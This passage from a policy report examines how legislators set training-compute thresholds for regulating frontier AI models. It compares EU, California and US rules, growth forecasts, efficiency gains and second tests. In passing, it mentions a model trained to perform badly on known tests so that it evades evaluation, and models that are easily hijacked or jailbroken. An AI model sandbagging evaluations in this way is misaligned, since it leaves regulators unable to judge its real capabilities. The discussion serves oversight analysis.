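| 15% | 5.3 × 10^25 |

All the probabilities here are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. But if a legislature published its assumptions, critics could say which one they rejected and work out how far the threshold should move, which they cannot do from the figure 10^26 alone. Someone who thinks 20% is much too high for models at 10^26, for example, would have a specific argument for raising the threshold.

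The European Commission only partly justifies its compute threshold for general-purpose models. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's draft guidelines set it at 10^22 FLOP and the final version raised it to 10^23. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the final number is the approximate compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the Commission's own formula, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP with about 17 trillion training tokens, and 10^22 with 1.7 trillion. Developers can tell from this explanation roughly what size of model the Commission had in mind, but it could support either threshold because both token counts are "a large amount of data".

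### Why round numbers, and how round

All the main thresholds are powers of ten, which are easy to remember and to write into a law, but not always easy to understand. The ABC News article describes 10^26 as a number of operations *per second*, but the laws' thresholds apply to the total. A run that reaches 10^26 operations in 100 days averages about 1.2 × 10^19 per second, so a threshold of 10^26 per second would be millions of times higher than the actual one.

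Round numbers also make it easier for jurisdictions to adopt the same threshold. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, so a developer can compare one total with one threshold. If the states had chosen 7 × 10^25, 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26, each number might have suited its state slightly better, but developers would have had to track all three. The benefit is smaller for developers who also operate in Europe, which uses a different power of ten. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so even a shared number would not guarantee the same result. Whether a model exceeds 10^26 could depend on whether the rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

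Rounding also avoids false precision, such as a threshold of 2.78 × 10^25 when the Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%. An error of that size justifies rounding to about 3 × 10^25, but not to 10^25 or 10^26, which are a factor of ten apart. The estimates that outsiders use to choose a threshold can be off by much more than 30%, but restricting the choice to powers of ten doesn't make them more accurate.

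A factor of ten is a coarse step, since the largest training runs take more than a year to grow that much. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At those rates, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 to 20 months. More recent models fit the lower rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, which would mean the largest known run grew 25-fold in the 28 months between their releases, or about fourfold a year.

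At these rates, a 30% error in a compute estimate equals about two months of growth, while moving to the next power of ten equals about a year and a half. Growth isn't smooth enough to predict exactly when a model will cross a given threshold. At fivefold a year, a model should have passed 10^26 about a year after GPT-4's release, but six months later no publicly available model had.

In the ten-model example, restricting the threshold to powers of ten adds one error when over-inclusion and under-inclusion are treated as equally bad. The best threshold overall is 3 × 10^25, which produces two errors, and the best power of ten is 10^26, which produces three.

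The loss can be greater when a miss is much worse than a needless burden. At a cost ratio of 10, a threshold of 7 × 10^24 has a total cost of 3. The best power of ten is 10^24, which burdens five harmless models for a total cost of 5. A legislator who rounded 7 × 10^24 to the nearest power of ten would choose 10^25 and miss the dangerous model at 9 × 10^24, for a total cost of 13.

A legislator can keep most of the benefits of round numbers while also considering thresholds that begin with a 3, such as 3 × 10^25. These are about as easy to remember as powers of ten, and including them makes each option roughly three times the one before, a gap still well beyond a 30% measurement error. SB 1047 used 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models, so the number is evidently not too awkward to write into a bill. But a European threshold of 3 × 10^25 in 2023 would probably have missed GPT-4, the one model that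 everybody agreed was among the most advanced.

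## How a fixed line changes meaning as training becomes more efficient

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about half the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and about a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4, released in 2025. The same threshold that once covered only a few of the world's largest models now covers many of a large developer's ordinary products.

Two trends change which models a fixed compute threshold covers. Developers spend more on training while chips get cheaper, so more models cross the threshold and it begins to look too low. Training methods also improve, so developers can reach a given capability with less compute. Increasingly capable models then fall below the threshold, which makes it look too high.

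### More models above the line

Training runs grow mainly because developers spend more on them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that spending on chips for the largest run grows about threefold a year. It also projects that each year a dollar will buy about 1.3 times as much computation and the largest runs will last about 13% longer. Multiplying these three factors gives yearly growth of 4.4 times, close to the 4.6 times that Epoch projects for training compute. A developer with a fixed budget benefits only from the cheaper chips. If it can afford 3 × 10^25 FLOP today, it will need more than four and a half years to reach 10^26.

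The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as they do now.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how this growth would affect the number of covered models. They used Epoch's dataset of notable models to model scenarios for how each year's releases would spread across levels of training compute, then counted the models above each threshold.

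| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The ranges for the fixed thresholds are 90% confidence intervals, and the figures for the moving threshold are median forecasts. The number of new models above the fixed thresholds grows each year. The count for the moving threshold is steadier because that threshold rises with the largest training run, so new models are covered only if developers keep increasing their compute.

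Epoch's median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030. A smooth curve through the last two figures gives nearly 140 at the end of 2028, close to the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts rely on the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

In Epoch's other scenarios, the number of models above 10^26 by 2030 depends heavily on investment. It is 61 if spending levels off once developers finish the computing clusters already under construction, and 528 if investors pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. Even the number above the moving threshold is less predictable than Kumar and Manning's medians suggest. Epoch expects 11 models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, but its extreme scenarios give 3 and 56.

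Both forecasts may understate a regulator's workload. Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them separately. Epoch's dataset also misses many small models. Epoch expects 10^26 to be an average amount of compute for a notable model by 2030, so its projections for that threshold could by then miss many models too.

The number of models so far is below Kumar and Manning's projected range. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which runs to about the middle of 2025, lists 33 models estimated to have reached 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that probably fell short but can't be ruled out. The total would have to grow from 33 by roughly 40% to 90% a year to reach the projected range.

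Only two of the listed models with a compute estimate exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch calls speculative. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, far below what Epoch has suggested elsewhere, so Epoch's estimates differ on whether it crossed the American threshold.

The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models released in the United States in 2025, 30 in China and 5 in South Korea. It reports that releases fell in every major region, whereas Epoch's median scenario assumes 18% growth a year. But the index counts notable models of every size, and its totals may rise as Epoch adds older models to the database. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to pass 10^25, which fits the forecasts better.

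### More capabilities below the line

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall very quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

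Falling training costs have two effects, according to Pilz and colleagues. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance. Their example has a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company can do so first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has moved on to more advanced models.

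The companies with the most compute therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and those capabilities later spread to others. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as specialised biology models that need little compute. Leaders can lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling and smaller developers catch up, but they can extend it by increasing their budgets or keeping their best methods secret. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, others get the capability without training a model themselves.

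Pilz and colleagues combine cheaper chips and better algorithms into one measure because both reduce the dollar cost of a capability. An analysis of a FLOP threshold has to separate them. Cheaper chips let a developer buy more operations, which can push its models over the threshold, while better algorithms reduce the number of operations a capability requires, which can bring models with that capability below it.

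If a capability takes C FLOP today and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C ÷ g^t

If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, just above the European threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take about 2.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, training would then cost about $8 million in the first case and $2 million in the second, even if chips get no cheaper.

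The same change can be expressed as *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained two years from now with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained today with about 8.9 × 10^26. The later model would still be exempt under a threshold of 10^26.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The best-known estimate of the yearly gain in training efficiency, threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The study started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. It then assumed that a model from a later year behaves as if it were larger and had more data, by factors that grow exponentially over time. The yearly gain was calculated from the growth rates that best fit the results of real models.

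That figure describes the initial training of models that predate the current generation. It excludes gains from reasoning training, which developers began to use heavily in 2024.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. In 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year. A study of prices for open models found about threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range of two- to sixfold, but takes it from a 2024 study.

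Some newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then related it to training compute with this equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). Ho and colleagues estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which implies that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

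The result is very sensitive to k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models in the same family share training methods but differ in compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The smaller that estimated effect, the more of the observed progress the equation attributes to better methods. The original Llama family implies a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

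The sixfold estimate is based on the most capable models. An estimate based on the models with the best training methods shows a larger gain of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The second estimate is more relevant to under-inclusion, because the most efficient developers determine when a dangerous model first appears below the threshold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a similar approach. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that were most capable for their training compute, and finds that the compute needed to match an earlier level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate includes gains from training after the initial run.

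These figures are probably too high for dangerous capabilities. Newer developers may have trained their models to do well on public tests, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, so some of the computation saved in training is instead needed when people use the model.

The table shows how long a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP would stay above the European threshold at different rates.

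| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best training methods | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
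| 16× | MIRI, low end | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the highest rate, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^23 within two years, below even the level the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things and because they depend on the level of performance chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, explains that better algorithms look unimportant when the level is easy, since early models could reach it with somewhat more compute. When the level is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress, because early methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it. Dangerous capabilities are more like the hard levels, which is a reason to expect faster efficiency gains for them than for simple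 tasks.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods. They compared the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

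Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size with training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so developers with little compute may have gained much less than a threefold yearly average suggests. That would slow the access effect for universities and individuals. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires extrapolating very far.

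Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. It finds that almost all the evidence points to gains of several times a year, and possibly ten times or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Legislators can therefore be fairly confident that required compute is falling quickly, but not about whether it is falling threefold or ninefold a year.

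### A falling line and a rising line

An absolute target calls for a falling threshold and a relative target usually calls for a rising one, so the two thresholds diverge quickly. The table starts both at 10^26 and assumes that training efficiency triples each year while the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold.

| Years | Threshold for an absolute target (FLOP) | Threshold for a relative target (FLOP) | Ratio |
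|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 225 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3,375 |

Each year the two thresholds move apart by a factor of 15, or 30 if efficiency improves sixfold. Two people can agree on every fact about AI progress and still give opposite advice about the threshold because they want it to catch different models. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, it becomes steadily too high for one target and too low for the other.

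If the target is absolute, a fixed threshold exempts models that are increasingly likely to be dangerous as training becomes more efficient. In the earlier invented example, models had a 2% chance of being dangerous at 10^25 FLOP and a 20% chance at 10^26, and a 10% cut-off probability put the threshold at 2.8 × 10^25. If training efficiency triples each year, the right threshold falls to 9.3 × 10^24 after one year and 3.1 × 10^24 after two. If the legislator keeps the original number, the chance that an exempt model just below it is dangerous rises from 10% to about 19% after one year and 27% after two.

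Raising the threshold for a relative target is harder than the table suggests, because the largest models aren't always the most capable. If the European Union had kept its threshold at about half the compute of the largest training run, as it was when GPT-4 was the largest, the threshold would have been roughly 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP after Grok 4. Of the models with a compute estimate on Epoch's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 would have been above it.

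Even a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run could have missed a leading model. After Grok-3, that threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25, although the figure could be as high as 10^26. Ho and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a capability score of 2.22, higher than GPT-4.5's 2.09. If Epoch's estimate is right, the threshold would have produced a false negative under Europe's own definition. A relative threshold should therefore follow the compute that the most capable models use, and rise more slowly when some developers reach the frontier with smaller runs.

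A falling threshold has a similar problem. Epoch AI, in a joint post with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, says that policymakers could simply update the threshold periodically if better algorithms for initial training were the only change. But distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training also affect how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and nobody understands well how these methods interact. A threshold cut by a factor of three each year would probably still be too high for models that rely heavily on distillation.

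### When a higher count means more errors

Epoch concludes from its projections that regulators will either need the capacity to deal with hundreds of models under a fixed threshold or have to change the threshold as technology advances. This is sound advice about workload, but a growing number of covered models does not prove that the threshold has become over-inclusive.

Suppose the law covers models trained with more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In the first year, developers release four models, trained with 2 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The next year they release seven, trained with 2 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25, 1.5 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26, 6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The law covers three models in the first year and five in the second.

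Under the absolute target, a model is dangerous if it has a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach in the first year and a third of that in the second. Under the relative target, a model belongs in the class if it used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run that year.

| | Covered models | Errors with the absolute target | Errors with the relative target |
|---|---|---|---|
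| First year | 3 | 2 false positives | None |
| Second year | 5 | 1 false negative | 3 false positives |

With the relative target, the extra covered models indicate over-inclusion. With the absolute target, the false positives disappear even though the rule covers more models. The rule's only error in the second year is the model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which now has the dangerous capability but falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold to cover fewer models would make the rule miss more models with that capability.

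The example assumes that every model gets the same capability from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues report a 41-fold spread in efficiency, so some inefficient or narrow models above the threshold would remain harmless. The number of false positives could grow if developers released enough of these models. But as efficiency improves, a given absolute capability should become more common among models at any fixed level of compute, so the *share* of covered models that are false positives should fall.

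The forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP is therefore of very little use for estimating errors until someone specifies what the threshold is meant to capture. If the target is the most advanced models of the day, most of the models above the threshold will probably fall outside that target by 2028. If the target is a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in 2025, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would reduce the compute needed to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Most of the models above 10^25 FLOP could then be true positives, and the more serious problem would be models below the threshold that also have the capability.

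A long list of true positives still strains the regulator, and each additional review may avert less harm. If anyone can already download a model with a dangerous capability, imposing duties on the next model with that capability won't keep the capability from someone who wants to misuse it. In the cut-off formula, A, the harm averted by covering a dangerous model, then falls, and the cut-off probability rises. This reduction in averted harm is a better argument for raising a threshold than the length of the list, but it depends on what is already available and on whether the duties could still prevent some other harm.

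### Whether better defences can justify a fixed line

Another argument against lowering the threshold is that society adapts. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous once companies have used similar models to find and fix the same flaws. A capability that was dangerous in 2025 may therefore no longer be dangerous in 2028, and a threshold lowered as that capability takes less compute to reach would then cover harmless models.

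Pilz and colleagues partly support this. The companies with the most compute keep developing the strongest models, so they can use those models to detect and counter attacks by people with weaker ones. Even if performance reaches a ceiling, these companies can run more copies of their models. Some defences don't need AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to produce a pathogen even if instructions are widely available.

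The time available to build these defences depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a leading company first reaches a capability with 10^26 FLOP, and a smaller developer has the budget for 10^24. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold each year and chips offer 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, the smaller developer can afford the capability after about 41 months. With a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, it takes about 27 months. If the leading company publishes the model's parameters, the smaller developer can get the capability immediately.

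The formula for a falling threshold can also account for better defences. Suppose that each year, defences improve so that a model needs d times as much effective compute to be dangerous, while algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g. The threshold should then be multiplied by d ÷ g each year. If d is 3 and g is 6, for example, it should halve every year. A fixed threshold is right for an absolute target based on risk only if defences improve as fast as training methods, so that d equals g.

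Nobody has measured d, and it surely differs between kinds of harm. Companies can distribute a software fix within days, though many users are slow to install it. Biological defenses may be much harder to develop. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defending people against AI-driven manipulation might require monitoring private messages, which many people would reject even if it worked.

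Because a general-purpose model can be dangerous in several ways, good defences against one danger aren't enough to justify a fixed threshold. If defences against cyberattacks keep pace with efficiency but defences against engineered pathogens don't improve, the threshold still has to fall threefold a year to catch models that could help make a pathogen. A separate rule for biological risks could let the general threshold stay where it is, but regulators would need a way other than compute to identify models that pose those risks.

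## Correcting the line with second tests and revisions

Moving a single compute threshold up or down always trades one error for the other. A legislator who wants fewer of both has to use information besides training compute, such as test results, the developer's finances or the kind of data in the training set. The law also needs a procedure for revising the threshold, because the right number changes every year.

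### Requiring both conditions or accepting either

If a law covers only models that exceed the compute threshold and also meet a second condition, the second condition can only remove models from coverage. Over-inclusion therefore falls or stays the same, and under-inclusion rises or stays the same. If the law instead covers any model that exceeds the threshold or meets the second condition, the second condition can only add models, so over-inclusion rises or stays the same and under-inclusion falls or stays the same.

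A second test can reduce both errors only if the legislator also moves the threshold, for instance by lowering it to catch more of the dangerous models and then using the test to exempt the harmless ones.

In the earlier ten-model example, the dangerous models used 0.9, 4, 8, 20 and 50 × 10^25 FLOP, and the harmless ones used 0.3, 0.6, 1.5, 2 and 6 × 10^25. Suppose an evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Nine models exceed a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and are evaluated. On average, the evaluation misses one dangerous model out of five and wrongly flags 0.4 harmless models out of four.

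The table compares this rule with three plain thresholds and two other ways of using the same evaluation. The costs are in units of one false positive and leave out the price of the evaluations.

| The rule covers a model if it is | False positives | Misses | Evaluations | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 × 10^24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Above 3 × 10^25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
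| Above 10^26 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Above 5 × 10^24 and flagged | 0.4 | 1 | 9 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Above 10^26, or flagged | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Above 10^26, or above 5 × 10^24 and flagged | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7 | 6.4 | 1 |

If the two errors are equally bad, evaluating everything above 5 × 10^24 gives a total loss of 1.4, lower than with any plain threshold. But that is only 0.6 lower than with a plain threshold at 3 × 10^25, and it doesn't include the burden of the nine evaluations. If each evaluation is more than about 7% as burdensome as a false positive, the plain threshold is better.

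If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless burden, the evaluation makes things worse. It spares 3.6 harmless models on average but releases one dangerous one, so the total harm rises from 4 to 10.4, counting each needless burden as 1. At this ratio, the evaluation would have to catch about 93% of dangerous models to be worth using, even if it were free.

The last rule in the table makes fewer errors in total than any other because it doesn't test the largest models. In this example every model above 10^26 is dangerous, so testing those models could only exempt some by mistake. Legislators can't be so sure that every model at the top of the range is dangerous, but a test is still most useful for models in the middle, where compute is the weakest predictor of danger.

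All these averages assume that the evaluation works equally well on every model. It may work worst on the models that matter most, such as a small, efficient model that its developer has trained to do badly on known tests.

### California's revenue test

California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that also meet a revenue test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to the most compute-intensive models of the largest companies.

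California still requires a developer that exceeds 10^26 operations but earns $500 million a year or less to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report. That report covers basics such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A larger developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

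The two tiers reduce the burden of a false positive on smaller firms, but they create a new kind of false negative, because revenue has no bearing on what a model can do. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing is in the lower tier no matter how dangerous its model is. The tiers also depend on the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $300 million last year and earns $3 billion this year stays in the lower tier until January. Legislators closed one loophole by counting the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the upper tier by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

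Enforcement is weaker in the lower tier too. The civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that never publishes its report faces no fine under that provision.

Legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The later increase to $500 million is harder to justify on those grounds. For a company with $200 million in revenue, The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations would be less than 1% of revenue.

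A revenue test also fails to catch efficient models below the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested these models and found them far more vulnerable than similar American ones to hijacking (taking control of a model) and jailbreaking (talking it out of its safeguards). These weak safeguards make DeepSeek's models plausible false negatives, but they don't prove that the models could contribute to a catastrophe, since weak safeguards matter only if a model has dangerous abilities.

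### Designation and rebuttal in Europe

The AI Act allows exceptions in both directions. Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results and its reach. For reach, the Act keeps the Spanish draft's test of 10,000 registered business users.

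Designation is an alternative to the compute condition, so it reduces under-inclusion. For example, it could cover a distilled model whose official compute total is very low. But the Commission's discretion can also lead to over-inclusion. Parameters, data and reach are proxies too, and the Commission could designate a popular model that has no dangerous ability. Designation also tends to come too late for duties that apply during training, because it relies on benchmark results and user numbers.

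Rebuttal works as an additional condition, except that the developer has to prove the model doesn't meet it. When a developer notifies the Commission that its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply. Rebuttal reduces over-inclusion, but each argument the Commission wrongly accepts adds an under-inclusion error. Such mistakes are more likely because the developer knows far more about its model than the Commission does.

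In the ten-model example, a plain threshold of 10^25 burdens three harmless models and misses the dangerous one at 9 × 10^24. Suppose half of the harmless models above the threshold and 5% of the dangerous ones win an exemption. Suppose the Commission also has an even chance of designating the missed model.

| Rule | False positives | Misses | Cost at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
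| With rebuttal | 1.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 |
| With rebuttal and designation | 1.5 | 0.7 | 8.5 |

Rebuttal alone is worthwhile only if wrongly exempting a model is less than 7.5 times as bad as wrongly regulating one. Combining rebuttal with designation reduces both errors. However, the assumed 50% chance of designation is generous, because the Commission first has to notice the model, and hardly anyone tests models below the threshold.

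### A lower threshold for biology

The 2023 US executive order used a different kind of alternative condition, a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This can make sense under the cut-off rule. A general language model trained with 10^23 operations has very little chance of being dangerous, but a model trained on viral genomes with the same compute might have a much higher one. If so, the probability reaches the cut-off at a lower level of compute for biological models, and their threshold should be lower too.

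A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous specialised models, but also more of the harmless ones, such as models that help breed crops or design enzymes. Many of these harmless models come from universities, which have less money for compliance than the companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

The order also left a gap by applying the lower threshold only to models trained *primarily* on biological sequences. A model trained with 10^25 operations on 40% biological data and 60% ordinary text would have escaped both thresholds, despite using far more biological data than many models the order covered. Even the 10^23 threshold is too high to catch some worrying models, probably including MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that produced thousands of toxic molecules.

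### Designation without a compute threshold

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), has no compute threshold. According to Mondaq, the order sets up a voluntary regime and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

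If the agency tests what models can do instead of setting a compute threshold, it can avoid the errors that come from using compute as a proxy. It could regulate a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exempt a huge harmless one. The tests would still make some errors. Applied to all ten models in the example, the evaluation described earlier would produce an average of one miss and 0.5 false positives.

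A second test reduces legal certainty because a developer can't predict the result before training. If the tests are classified, as an intelligence agency's may well be, the developer can't easily check or dispute the result, and outside researchers can't estimate the error rates. A voluntary regime can also miss models whose developers decline to take part.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". The group does not tie this claim to the June order, and officials may describe the same events differently. But a company blocked under unspecified criteria could not know whether changing its model would help it get released.

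### Regulating developers instead of models

All these devices still determine coverage model by model, at least in part. In a Carnegie paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

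They also argue that training compute is becoming harder to define. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, legislators have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, its training never ends. And if a covered model helps invent a more efficient design, legislators have to decide whether the next model, trained below the threshold with that design, should also be covered. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could choose whatever accounting kept their models just below the threshold.

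Their other main argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company may fail to guard a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may run a system made up of dozens of small models, none of which used much compute. Rules for the whole company could address these dangers, which rules about handling large models would miss.

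A company-wide rule also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, legislators have to decide whether a small update to an existing model requires a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in its systems.

A spending trigger would also avoid discouraging developers from testing for danger. If the law covered only models that had shown dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to test for them. A company covered because of its spending gains no exemption by not testing. The disincentive to test is a serious problem for any rule that relies on developers' own evaluations, but less serious when the government runs the tests.

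The accuracy of a spending trigger depends on who makes the models. Suppose two large companies made all five dangerous models in the ten-model example, as well as the harmless one at 6 × 10^24. A rule covering everything those companies make would produce one false positive and no misses, which no compute threshold can match. If a small, efficient firm instead made the dangerous models at 9 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25, the same rule would miss both.

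Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might split its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The reply is convincing for large American companies, whose spending is hard to hide, but less so for foreign ones.

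The other objection is under-inclusion. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

They also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible for a relative target, but for an absolute target, a dollar threshold becomes outdated even faster than a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about fifteenfold in two years. Companies spending far less than $1 billion could then afford to train it.

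One proposed compromise is to use compute as the trigger but apply the duties to the whole company. California's law already does this in part. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a "frontier developer", which must report on its models and also has duties towards its employees. For example, it may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

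### The California working group's comparison

California's expert working group, which reported in June 2025, was more sceptical of developer-level tests. It compared four kinds of threshold by when people could know the result, how easy it was to measure and whether outsiders could check it.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the result is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small but influential developers |
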